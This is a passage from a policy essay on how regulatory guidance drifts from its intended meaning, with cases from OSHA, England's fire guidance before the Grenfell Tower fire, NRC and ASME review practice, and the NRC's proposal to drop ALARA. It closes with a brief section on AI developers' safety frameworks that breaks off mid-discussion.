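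Workers at the dealers had a reason to go to court but were in a weaker position to do so. The United Steelworkers union asked to join the case on OSHA's side, saying that some of its members might work at affected sites. The court refused because the union had not shown that any did, but it still considered the union's arguments. The trade associations did not have this problem because their members were the businesses that would have to pay.

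There is a good case for consulting people before imposing new costs on them. Dealers had relied on OSHA's answer for 23 years, and they knew about problems OSHA needed to consider, such as the shortage of contractors and the chance that ammonia would end up in tanks on farms. The NRC's backfit rule protects reactor licensees for similar reasons. But consultation in 1992 might also have helped, because somebody could have asked why a test based on a dealer's customers was a good measure of how much ammonia could escape.

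## England's fire guidance and the cladding on Grenfell Tower

OSHA's 1992 letter made clear which businesses it exempted. By contrast, when the British government department responsible for building rules in England added the words "filler material" to its fire guidance in December 2006, it did not explain them. On 14 June 2017, fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The aluminium panels on its walls had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. After the fire, the department argued that the words "filler material" had ruled out such panels, but many people in the construction industry had understood the guidance to allow them.

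### A short requirement and a detailed guide

For most of the time since the Great Fire of London in 1666, English building law has prescribed particular materials and methods, but since 1985 the Building Regulations have mainly stated the results a building must achieve. Under requirement B4(1), external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire over them. The requirement doesn't specify materials or tests, so builders look for those in Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety.

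The guidance is not binding, but under the Building Act 1984, proof that a builder followed it tends to count against liability, and proof that he did not tends to establish it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concludes that this legal weight encouraged the industry to treat the guidance as rules. Some designers and contractors aimed only to follow the document and gave little thought to B4(1) itself. The Inquiry also points out that following the guidance does not ensure compliance with the regulations.

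### What Class 0 measures

In 2017 Approved Document B recommended that any external surface more than 18 metres above the ground be Class 0 or meet a European alternative. A product qualified as Class 0 if it consisted entirely of materials of limited combustibility, which hardly burn, or if it passed two small-scale tests. The first test measured how far flame spread across the surface, and the second measured how much the product added to a fire. To pass the second, a product needed an overall index of no more than 12 and a sub-index of no more than 6.

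Neither test required the inside of a product to be non-combustible. A thin metal skin does not spread flame, and it can shield the plastic behind it during a small test. But a large fire on a building can melt the skin or get in at the edges.

When the government introduced Class 0 in 1965, its definition would have excluded panels like Grenfell's. A product with a combustible base qualified only if a non-combustible layer at least 3.2 millimetres (an eighth of an inch) thick covered any exposed face. The aluminium skins on such panels are typically half a millimetre thick. The 1972 regulations dropped the thickness rule and let products qualify by a fire test, but specified that a surface bonded to another material had to pass together with that material. This clarification disappeared in 1985, when the definition moved into Approved Document B. A reader could then think that a metal surface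 qualified whatever was underneath it.

The definition also appeared under a heading about internal linings. Anthony Burd, one of the officials responsible for the guidance, could not tell the Grenfell Tower Inquiry why anyone had thought the definition suitable for the outside of a building.

### How a plastic core could seem acceptable

Suppose that a designer in 2014 wants to put aluminium panels with a polyethylene core on a tall block of flats. She could reason from Approved Document B as follows:

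1. Paragraph 12.5 offers two routes. The wall can follow paragraphs 12.6 to 12.9, or it can pass a large-scale fire test. She chooses the first.
2. Under paragraph 12.6 and Diagram 40, the outer surface should be Class 0. The panel's certificate says that it is.
3. Paragraph 12.7 requires limited combustibility of "any insulation product, filler material (not including gaskets, sealants and similar) etc." Its heading is "Insulation Materials/Products". The panel's core is there to stiffen two thin sheets of metal, not to keep the building warm, so she decides that the paragraph does not apply.
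4. No other paragraph sets a limit for the core, so she accepts the panel at any height.

The government disagrees with the third step. In its view, "filler" includes whatever fills the space between the two metal skins, so the core had to be of limited combustibility, which ruled out polyethylene.

The inquiry rejected that interpretation because an ordinary reader would not take the words that way. This seems right, since "filler" had no settled technical meaning, the heading is about insulation, and gaskets and sealants close gaps. The government's interpretation would also, oddly, allow a solid sheet of plastic with a Class 0 rating on the wall, because it isn't filling anything, but not the same plastic between two sheets of aluminium.

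The designer would still have missed the warning in paragraph 12.5 that combustible materials in a cladding system might present a risk in tall buildings. Earlier editions added that this was so "even though the provisions for external surfaces in Diagram 40 may have been satisfied". The department removed those words in 2006, and neither official who worked on the revision could give a satisfactory reason. Without that wording, it was easier to treat a Class 0 certificate as all that was needed.

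### The large-scale test

The second route was a test called BS 8414. A laboratory builds the complete cladding system on a rig at least six metres high above a fire chamber, then lights a stack of wood that releases up to three megawatts. Sensors record temperatures 2.5 and 5 metres above the chamber's opening. The system fails if, within 15 minutes of the lower sensors reaching 200°C, the upper sensors record a temperature rise of more than 600°C that lasts at least 30 seconds.

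This test is much closer to a real fire than the tests for Class 0, because it exposes the insulation, gaps and panels to fire together. But a result applies only to the system tested, so changing the insulation requires a new test. The scientists who had chosen the 600°C threshold also could not explain its basis to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which got the impression that it came from discussion rather than data. Even so, panels with a polyethylene core would have failed the test by a wide margin, as the department had known since 2001.

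### Where "filler" came from

On 6 January 2005 a fire at The Edge, a 19-storey block in Salford, spread from a second-floor balcony to the roof within ten minutes over aluminium panels with polystyrene cores. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that still investigated fires for the department, noted that the guidance restricted only insulation. But the polystyrene was used to stiffen the panels, and BRE called it "a low cost filler".

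Twelve days after the fire, Brian Martin, a BRE employee who worked part-time in the department, sent Burd a possible amendment that would have required insulation "or any other material used in ventilated cavities" to be of limited combustibility. They decided this went too far, because it would rule out materials they considered acceptable. The draft that went to public consultation in July 2005 mentioned only insulation. In response, the National House Building Council, which inspects new homes, asked whether panels with a polystyrene "filler" were allowed on tall buildings.

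The term "filler material" first appeared in a one-page draft that Martin wrote on 22 November 2006. The exclusion of gaskets and sealants came later, in the version that Burd approved on 18 December as the final proofs went to press. The department did not consult the public on the new words or put them to its independent advisory committee, and its circular listing the main changes did not mention them. Martin accepted that the department had made the change quietly to avoid a fuss, and he and Burd both said they had wanted readers to work out for themselves what "filler" covered.

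The officials' original intent does seem to have included the cores of panels. The Edge is the obvious reason for the change, and BRE had used the same word for the polystyrene. But readers cannot follow an intent that officials don't disclose. The industry followed the ordinary meaning of the words from the beginning, while the officials had a stricter one in mind. In most of the earlier cases, by contrast, readers gradually moved away from a text's purpose.

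### What earlier fires and tests had shown

There were warnings before The Edge. The table shows the evidence that, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, reached the department or BRE before 2006.

| Date | Event | Evidence | Effect on the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Fire at Knowsley Heights, Merseyside | Fire covered one side of an 11-storey block with Class 0 plastic panels | In 1992, more advice on barriers inside cavities, Class 0 for both faces of a panel, and a general warning |
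| 1994 | BRE's tests of ten cladding systems | Fire spread over Class 0 sheets to the top of the rig | None |
| June 1999 | Fire at Garnock Court, Irvine, Scotland | Fire climbed from the fifth floor to the roof; one resident died | Led to a parliamentary inquiry |
| December 1999 | Report by a committee of MPs | Cladding should be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test | In 2000, the test became an alternative to Class 0 |
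| 2001–2002 | More BRE tests | Seven of 11 products sold as Class 0 did not meet it | None |

BRE's investigators at Knowsley Heights seem to have believed that Class 0 meant non-combustible. They therefore concentrated on the missing cavity barriers, which are meant to stop fire rising behind cladding, and did not examine what the panels had contributed. In 1994 Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, studied ten cladding systems, chosen because builders were using similar ones, and concluded that small-scale tests did not reflect the hazard of a whole system.

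At Garnock Court, BRE's tests showed that the panels did not meet Class 0 and probably never had. The fire therefore gave no direct evidence against Class 0 itself, though the Knowsley Heights fire and Connolly's tests already had. BRE told the local council what the tests had shown, but its report to the department left out every reference to Class 0, as well as a suggestion to use non-combustible materials. The inquiry thinks somebody probably removed the references deliberately, but could not establish who or why.

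The committee of MPs wrote that the government should not wait for a fire with many deaths before acting. Officials told the minister, Nick Raynsford, that none of the committee's recommendations was substantial. Their written advice did not mention the committee's view that cladding should be entirely non-combustible unless a full-scale test had shown it to be safe.

### The panel that passed and failed

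In BRE's tests of 2001 and 2002, one of the four products that met Class 0 was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core. BRE also tested it at full scale. Molten aluminium was falling from the front after about three minutes. After five minutes, the flames were 20 metres high, roughly twice the height of the rig, and staff put out the fire less than a minute later.

The same product had passed the test that counted under Diagram 40 but failed the more realistic one almost at once. Despite this clear result, BRE's report said only that the panel had been one of the worst performers in other tests and that the matter "may require further consideration". BRE's scientists believed that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings, but thought it was the department's job to decide what to do. Burd seems to have expected BRE to explain how serious the result was.

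Burd and Martin both told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that using the panels on tall buildings would have broken requirement B4(1). On that view, the law already prohibited this use, so Class 0 could stay in the guidance. The argument is correct about the law, but the department was still publishing guidance that accepted the surface of a wall its own officials thought illegal. Martin could not explain why the department did this.

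The department also kept Class 0 when it introduced European fire classes in 2002. In research it had paid for, 31 of 35 products that met Class 0 reached European Class B or better, while one reached only Class C, two Class D and one Class E. The department accepted Class B as an alternative and did not find out whether builders were widely using the four products that fell short. Class 0 was meant to stay for about three years while manufacturers adjusted, but it lasted until December 2018.

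The inquiry considered whether officials had suppressed the 2001 test and found no evidence that they had deliberately ignored a known danger. It thinks the department shelved the results and then forgot them. Witnesses were recalling events from about 20 years earlier and said they could not remember some details, which may never become clear. But nobody published the results until after the inquiry had begun.

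### The coroner's recommendation after Lakanal House

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. It spread up and down the building, past panels that contained plastic. Eleven days later Martin, by then a full-time official, wrote that he did not think Approved Document B would need to change. Before the end of the month he told BRE that it did not need to visit the site again. David Crowder, one of BRE's two investigators, had not yet started comparing the building with the guidance, and he later told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he was disappointed. Martin had some grounds for his view, because the edition that applied to Lakanal House predated the 2006 changes, but those changes included the word "filler", which he had never explained.

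In March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, recommended that the department review Approved Document B, particularly its guidance on the spread of fire over external walls, and make it understandable to everyone who had to use it. Eric Pickles, the secretary of state, replied that he expected a new edition in 2016–17, but the department had not published it by the time of the Grenfell Tower fire.

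Senior civil servants told the inquiry that the government's desire to deregulate had put them under pressure. This pressure also affected BRE, whose contract from November 2012 prohibited it from recommending changes to the guidance unless the department asked. As far as the inquiry knows, the department never asked. In all its final reports from 2001 to 2015, including the one that described The Edge, BRE used the same paragraph to state that recent fires had reaffirmed the overall effectiveness of the regulations and Approved Document B.

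BRE's monitoring of fires was also limited. Its budget allowed about 15 minutes for each one, and it relied largely on news reports. In 2010 it recorded a fire at Sudbury House in London without noticing that the cladding had burned, although a video posted online that day showed flames moving up the outside. Both that building and Taplow House, where a fire spread in 2012, had aluminium panels with polyethylene cores. Officials gave little weight to a series of cladding fires in the United Arab Emirates, because they believed that British regulation was stricter and that nobody was fitting such panels in Britain.

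According to the inquiry, the department could have discovered by July 2014 that the panels were widely used and that many in the industry thought a Class 0 surface made them acceptable at any height. Martin could have had no doubt of this after early 2016. At an industry meeting that March, he finally said that "filler" included the core of a panel, but only a small group heard him. He had worried that manufacturers might sue if he named their products, and that people would ask how "filler" had got into the guidance without consultation.

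Keeping to Pickles's timetable might not have saved Grenfell Tower. Its refurbishment ran from 2012 to 2016, so a new edition in 2016–17 would probably have come after the panels were installed. A one-page notice in 2013 or early 2014, saying that the core of a panel must be of limited combustibility, could have arrived in time. The department could have written one without a full review, since Martin already had his own interpretation of the word.

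### What the guidance does not explain

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no single cause of the fire, and the wording of Approved Document B was only part of what went wrong. The inquiry also found that manufacturers were dishonest about how their products behaved in fire. Arconic, which made Grenfell's panels, sold them as flat sheets. According to the inquiry, fabricators could rivet these to a frame or fold them into trays, called cassettes, and hang them on hidden rails. Arconic's own tests had shown that the cassettes were far more dangerous than the riveted panels, and the inquiry found that the company concealed this from the market.

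Clearer guidance offers little protection against misleading certificates, because a designer who relies on one will go wrong however the guidance is worded. The seven failures in BRE's tests suggest that false claims were common, though they could also mean that the Class 0 tests gave inconsistent results. But the polyethylene panel BRE tested was Class 0 and satisfied Diagram 40 without any false claim, so in that case the guidance itself was at fault.

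The inquiry found that the designers of the refurbishment failed in a different way, by relying on the guidance without considering the legal requirement itself. If they had asked whether a wall covered in polyethylene would adequately resist the spread of fire, the definition of "filler" would hardly have mattered. They also had less excuse for the insulation behind the panels, most of which was combustible plastic foam. Paragraph 12.7 plainly excluded such foam unless the whole system had passed a large-scale test.

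It is still fair to expect more of the department than of an architect, because the department had seen a Class 0 panel burn to the top of a test rig in minutes. An architect who found a Class 0 certificate and a paragraph about insulation had official guidance that seemed to support her.

### After the fire

The government replaced much of the disputed guidance with binding prohibitions. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's summary, one bans metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the external walls of buildings of any height. Another requires materials in the external walls of buildings over 18 metres to reach European class A2-s1, d0. A2 materials hardly burn, "s1" means they give off little smoke, and "d0" means they produce no flaming droplets. The old alternative to Class 0, B-s3, d2, set no limit on smoke or droplets. Designers no longer have to decide whether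 a plastic core is a filler, although they still need to know what counts as part of the wall.

The UK government responded to the inquiry on 26 February 2025 in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), which opens with the deputy prime minister's apology for failing to keep the residents safe. That month it also put Approved Document B under "continuous review", according to a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Approved Document B Consultation* (2026). A wider review of all building safety guidance is also under way. The government reported that the Building Safety Regulator had appointed an expert panel for this review in July 2025, and expected an interim report in spring 2026. The regulator became a separate public body in January 2026, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

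On 25 March 2026 the Building Safety Regulator opened a consultation on further changes to Approved Document B, this time letting the public comment on the wording before publication. The changes include revised provisions on combustible materials in external walls and a requirement for evacuation lifts in some residential buildings, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Approved Document B fire safety review enters 14 week consultation* (2026). The journal gave 1 July as the closing date, but the regulator's consultation page, *Review of Approved Document B*, gave 17 June. The regulator was responding to one of the inquiry's 58 recommendations and had fully considered another, but it left possible changes from two more for later.

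## Ways of reviewing guidance, and what they catch

England put its fire guidance under continuous review only after the Grenfell Tower fire. Nuclear regulators and engineering societies have routinely reviewed their guidance for decades, but most of these reviews cover new text or a single plant. Few examine whether people still read an old interpretation as originally intended.

| Review | What starts it | Who does it | What it sees | What it tends to miss |
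|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's Committee to Review Generic Requirements | NRC staff propose a document for many plants | Senior NRC managers | New demands, and wording that could create them | Letters to one plant; how readers later use the text |
| Periodic review of NRC regulatory guides | The calendar, about every five years | NRC staff responsible for the guide | Problems the staff already know about | Misreadings nobody has reported |
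| ASME inquiry | A user's written question | The committee responsible for the code | The disputed words | The circumstances behind the question |
| Periodic safety review | The calendar, usually every ten years | The operator, with the regulator checking | The whole plant against current standards | Errors in those standards |
| Comparison between countries | A design or an accident crosses a border | Regulators or companies | Readings that differ | Readings that everyone shares |

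### The committee that reads new NRC documents

The NRC set up its Committee to Review Generic Requirements (CRGR) in 1981, partly to control the many new demands that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Edward Jordan, the committee's chairman, describes one afternoon meeting in *Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 163* (1989). Five members, two of them substitutes, considered four proposals and supported them all, three with changes to the wording.

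One proposal concerned flooding and other ways trouble in one plant system can disable another. In June 1988 the staff wanted licensees to certify that they had analysed their plants for flooding, and described this as a check on compliance with existing licences. The committee agreed that flooding needed attention, but recommended that the staff treat the demand as a backfit and state that it was necessary for safety. By May 1989 the staff had dropped the certification and moved flooding into plant examinations the agency had already requested. In the attachments to the staff's letter, the committee also changed "requires" to "calls for" and "requirements" to "actions".

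This is worth catching because a demand that looks like a compliance check can get around the backfit rule. But the committee reads a document before anyone has used it, and even a careful reader of the 1986 reply about "any one spurious actuation" might not have foreseen that engineers would apply it to the whole plant.

### Reviewing regulatory guides by the calendar

The NRC's long-standing policy is to review each regulatory guide about every five years. The staff member responsible fills in a short form covering known technical or regulatory problems, the effect of leaving them alone, and the work needed to fix them. The staff then keep the guide, revise it, withdraw it, or note problems for future consideration.

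The word "known" limits what this can find. If licensees have misread a guide for ten years and inspectors share their reading, nobody will know of a problem to report. A better form would also require the reviewer to describe how licensees currently apply the guide and compare a few examples with the record from when the staff wrote it. The schedule also doesn't cover every kind of guidance. The reply about spurious actuations was in a generic letter, so a review of regulatory guides would not necessarily have included it.

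### How ASME answers questions about its code

NRC regulations incorporate large parts of ASME's code for boilers, pressure vessels and reactor components. Anyone may send ASME a written question about what the code means. ASME asks for a precise question without unnecessary background, worded if possible so that its committee can answer yes or no. It publishes the question with the reply.

ASME publishes both the question and the reply, which is an advantage over the fire door memo, whose question was no longer in the file. But ASME leaves out the background, so a later reader can't tell whether the question came from a two-day job or an eight-month one. The committee can reconsider a reply if someone brings it new information.

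ASME has a useful rule for text that fails to convey its intended meaning. The committee may issue an "intent interpretation", but only if it also revises the code. Under such a rule, the English officials who wrote "filler material" could not have left their stricter meaning undisclosed for nine years.

The NRC recognises ASME as the official interpreter of the code, but does not accept an interpretation that conflicts with NRC requirements or could harm a plant's operation. A licensee with a favourable reply from ASME may therefore still be in violation.

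A Code Case, by contrast, permits an alternative to the code's rules or covers a material or method that the code does not yet address. Code Cases used to expire after three years unless the committee renewed them. ASME abolished automatic expiry in 2005, and a case now stays available until the committee annuls it. Manufacturers can therefore rely on a case for longer, but the change removed the only occasion on which the committee had to review every case.

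The NRC reviews Code Cases itself before licensees may use them. It approves some, attaches conditions to others and lists those it rejects. The review is slow. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the agency planned to approve the 2023 edition of the code and a new batch of cases in January 2027.

### Ten-yearly reviews and foreign regulators

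Many countries require a periodic safety review of each reactor, usually every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards in areas such as design, physical condition, natural hazards and experience elsewhere. The regulator then decides what the operator must improve. The United States relies on continuous oversight instead of requiring these reviews.

Such a review can add up small departures that a regulator would otherwise see one at a time, which was Miranda's worry about the valves at Byron and Braidwood. It works less well when the standard itself is wrong. Japan's government asked utilities to carry out reviews every ten years from 1992, yet the guidance that left out long blackouts remained in place until after the Fukushima accident.

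A foreign regulator's reading can expose that kind of error, as the American and French blackout rules might have done in Japan. Differences in interpretation also appear when a company tries to build one design in several countries. France, Finland and the United Kingdom all expect a reactor's control and safety systems to be sufficiently independent of each other. In 2009 their regulators jointly objected that the computerised systems of the EPR, a French-designed reactor, were too closely connected. The British and Finnish versions then gained a hardwired backup that runs without software, while France accepted a computer-based arrangement.

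*Different Interpretations of Regulatory Requirements* (Carson, 2021), written for the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, collects cases from four reactor suppliers in which national regulators interpreted the same safety principles differently, forcing the suppliers to change designs or delaying their licences. The differences often came from group discussions or the views of particular inspectors rather than from the written requirements. Carson argues that many of the changes brought no clear gain in safety. That may be true, but suppliers have little reason to complain about a regulator who asks for less, so their accounts probably miss interpretations that are too lenient.

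No published study seems to measure how often any of these reviews finds a misread text. No one can calculate a rate from Carson's examples, and GAO's audit found that the NRC could not count some of its exceptions. A researcher could draw a random sample of old interpretations, compare each with the question it answered and with current practice, and check whether earlier reviewers had noticed any difference. Until someone does this, claims that one kind of review works better than another rest on individual cases.

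### What courts and presidents have required

US courts review interpretations only when somebody sues. In 2006 the Labor Department told employers that mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then reversed itself in 2010 without consulting the public. The federal appeals court in Washington had held since 1997 that an agency must consult the public before substantially changing a settled interpretation of its own regulation. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that doctrine because the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue an interpretation without consultation, and so lets it change one the same way. The agency may have to explain the change more fully if people have relied on the old interpretation.

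OSHA still lost its case over fertiliser dealers the following year, because a separate statute required it to consult.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned how far a court should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted his disability benefits to start from an earlier date, and the government had refused because of how it interpreted "relevant" records. The Supreme Court kept deference but narrowed it. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and find the regulation still ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, be its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgement. A court should not defer to a reading that the agency invented for the lawsuit, or one that unfairly surprises the people it regulates.

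An inspector's remark or a junior official's letter would usually fail this test. A sudden return to a rule's original intent after 20 years might also fail, since it would surprise everyone who had relied on the looser reading. A loose reading that suits both the agency and the industry may never come before a judge.

Presidents have repeatedly changed how agencies must handle guidance. In 2007 George W. Bush ordered White House review of significant guidance documents, and Barack Obama revoked the order in 2009. In October 2019 Donald Trump told agencies to put all their guidance on searchable websites, treat any they didn't post as withdrawn, and let the public petition for changes. Joe Biden revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump revoked Biden's revocation in January 2025. A searchable list would help people find old exceptions, so it's a pity that the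 duty to keep one has changed with the president.

The following month Trump ordered independent agencies such as the NRC to submit their rules for White House review. The same order bars executive branch employees from advancing a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

### Harder to issue, harder to correct

Consultation and committee review should prevent some bad interpretations, but if corrections have to go through the same steps, the mistakes that get through will last longer. If they last more than twice as long, more of them will be in force at any time, even if review stops half of all mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency issues ten bad interpretations a year and takes four years on average to correct each one, so about 40 are in force at any time. If a new procedure stops half of them but raises the average correction time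 to ten years, about 50 will be in force.

OSHA's retail exemption was far easier to create than to remove. *Perez* avoids that imbalance by letting agencies correct interpretations as easily as they issue them. But licensees then can't rely on an answer for long, a complaint that the backfit rule and its appeals exist to address.

Temporary corrections would ease the conflict. An agency could suspend a doubtful reading at once for new applicants, keep it in place for existing ones for a fixed period, and consult during that time. It could also set expiry dates, so that someone has to argue for keeping each text. This works only if renewals are properly scrutinized, and an agency with hundreds of texts expiring at once would be tempted to renew them in bulk.

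### The NRC's wholesale revision

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance comprehensively, a much larger task than a periodic review. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the NRC had 18 months to do this. The order also set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors.

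The American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the NRC presented a timetable that met the executive order's 18-month deadline of 23 November. By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 15 of the order's rules with planned completion dates after that deadline, including the main rules on reactor licensing and radiation.

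Revising everything together helps staff find contradictions between documents and makes the agency state its choices openly, but the pace makes this harder. The public had until 31 August to comment on both the radiation proposal and the 553-page reactor licensing proposal, which came out a day apart. According to ASNT (2026), a society for materials testing, several participants at a public meeting called the comment period for the radiation rule too short, and the NRC had rejected requests to extend it. White House reviewers spend an average of 70 days on an NRC rule, while the public typically gets 30, according to a count by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

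Staff losses may matter even more for original intent, because the most senior and experienced people are the most likely to remember why a text exists. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said at a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost those people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

FedScoop reports on a final rule that lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested. Supporters considered the old route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule would weaken independent review. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a subsection stating that the rule does not change the agency's safety standards. The accompanying guidance took effect on 23 November after 56 comment submissions on a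 draft, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

Consultation also changed an NRC rule on contested licensing hearings, in which members of the public can challenge an application. In the rule it published on 3 November, the NRC dropped its proposals to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue the merits before it had admitted their case. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes both proposals. Challengers must now name the legal requirement behind each objection, which could at least reveal disputed interpretations.

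Another change removes a possible source of corrections. On 17 November the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that had backed the 2006 letter on spurious actuations. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the panel would lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. It would also stop reviewing the agency's safety research every three years. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would focus the panel's expertise on new and significant issues, and the panel's chairman welcomed it. The commissioners can still ask the panel for a study, but they would first have to know of an issue to raise. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

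The revision also gives some old texts new uses. In October the NRC proposed using a table it had developed for labelling containers to set how much radioactive material people may hold without a licence. The NRC considers the table a better guide to risk than the old list, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026). The agency announced the new purpose and invited comments, so this is not interpretive drift. But the assumptions behind a table made for warning labels may not suit material that nobody will inspect.

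### Had the dose principle become too strict?

The most heated argument over the order is about ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable". NRC rules limit a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and the public's to 0.1 rem. ALARA also requires licensees to make every reasonable effort to stay below those limits, taking cost into account. The agency's July 2026 proposal would remove ALARA.

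ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. On this model, each rem avoided brings the same expected benefit, so the science alone gives no point at which to stop. Cost has to supply one. Suppose that avoiding one rem for one person is worth $5,000. Shielding that costs $20,000 and saves ten such units costs $2,000 for each, so it is reasonable. If a further $60,000 would save only two more, each would cost $30,000, and the licensee can stop. (Only the method matters here.)

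In 2021 the NRC explained the requirement in much the same way when it rejected three petitions against the linear model. Compliance depended on whether a licensee had taken reasonable measures, not on whether it had reached the lowest possible dose. The NRC stands by that account in its 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, and adds that licensees and regulators have often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point" and that the main problem lies in implementation. Licensees vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a dose, and they generally spend well above the value the NRC publishes. According to the American Institute of Physics, the NRC presents dropping the term as a way to restore the principle's original intent.

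People outside the agency also say that interpretation of the rules has drifted towards strictness. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called ALARA a fair idea that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures (Texas Public Radio, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). Advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection shaped the NRC's rules, and one of the commission's members told the American Nuclear Society that she sees the principle as something to consider when setting limits, not when applying them (*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*).

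The evidence about spending is less conclusive than the NRC suggests. A company may spend more than the NRC's benchmark because inspectors press it to, or because it wants to save money on the extra surveys and access restrictions that areas with more radiation need. The NRC estimates that its whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with decades of ruinous over-compliance. But the estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh expects the main gains to come from new, smaller reactors, not existing ones.

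Nieh compares ALARA to a rule telling motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable below the speed limit. The comparison vividly conveys the uncertainty, but most US states require drivers to choose a reasonable speed for the conditions as well as obey the limit. People can accept a vague standard alongside a precise one if enforcement is sensible.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the 2024 law to modernise nuclear regulation, defended the principle as a "foundational safeguard" in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute replied in the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate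 a landmark radiation* (2026) that plants would keep reducing doses and would not "let everything run up to the limits". He is probably right about most existing plants, which already have the equipment and habits, but a company designing a new plant under the new rule may have less reason to pay for them.

Others complain that the NRC has changed too little. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) points out that the agency kept the linear model despite the order to reconsider it. It cites Idaho National Laboratory researchers who recommended a limit of 0.5 rem for the public, five times the current one. The NRC answered that the evidence does not support a fixed threshold for cancer risk. A legal summary, Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), argues that keeping the model makes the rule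 easier to defend in court, because little new evidence has appeared since the agency endorsed the model in 2021.

ALARA probably did drift in some places, since the NRC's official account of it is far from the practice the agency describes. But the agency's remedy would change the requirement itself, not just correct a misreading. The NRC could have written a stopping point into the rule, such as a cost per unit of dose above which a licensee need do no more. Its proposed "graded approach" instead ties particular duties to particular doses, such as training for workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and removes the general duty to reduce doses further where reasonably possible. The proposal would also let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year total. These choices may be defensible, but the NRC should defend them as changes to the requirement.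 In September, it expected to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027.

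## Interpretation and review in AI safety frameworks and laws

The NRC is revising rules and guidance that it built up over half a century. Developers of advanced AI have had written safety rules only since 2023, but they and their critics already disagree about what some of those rules mean.

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it will then apply. The developer tests each new model against these capability thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must have the specified safeguards in place before releasing the model or, at the highest level, before developing it further. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. The European Union's AI Act now requires the largest developers to have one, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required them to publish theirs and keep to it.

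### Who interprets a framework

The developer usually interprets its own framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of the company's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top executives then make the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees the executives.

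When it is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The framework names nobody to settle other doubts about its wording. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must announce this publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It does not have to announce an interpretation that has the same practical effect.

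*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism stated in its title. The framework uses the word "require" many times, but executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so its requirements hold only if executives are willing to follow them.

### The rule about misaligned models

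On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its safety framework. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports that it was the first to pass the company's thresholds in all three of its cyber tests. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous version. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

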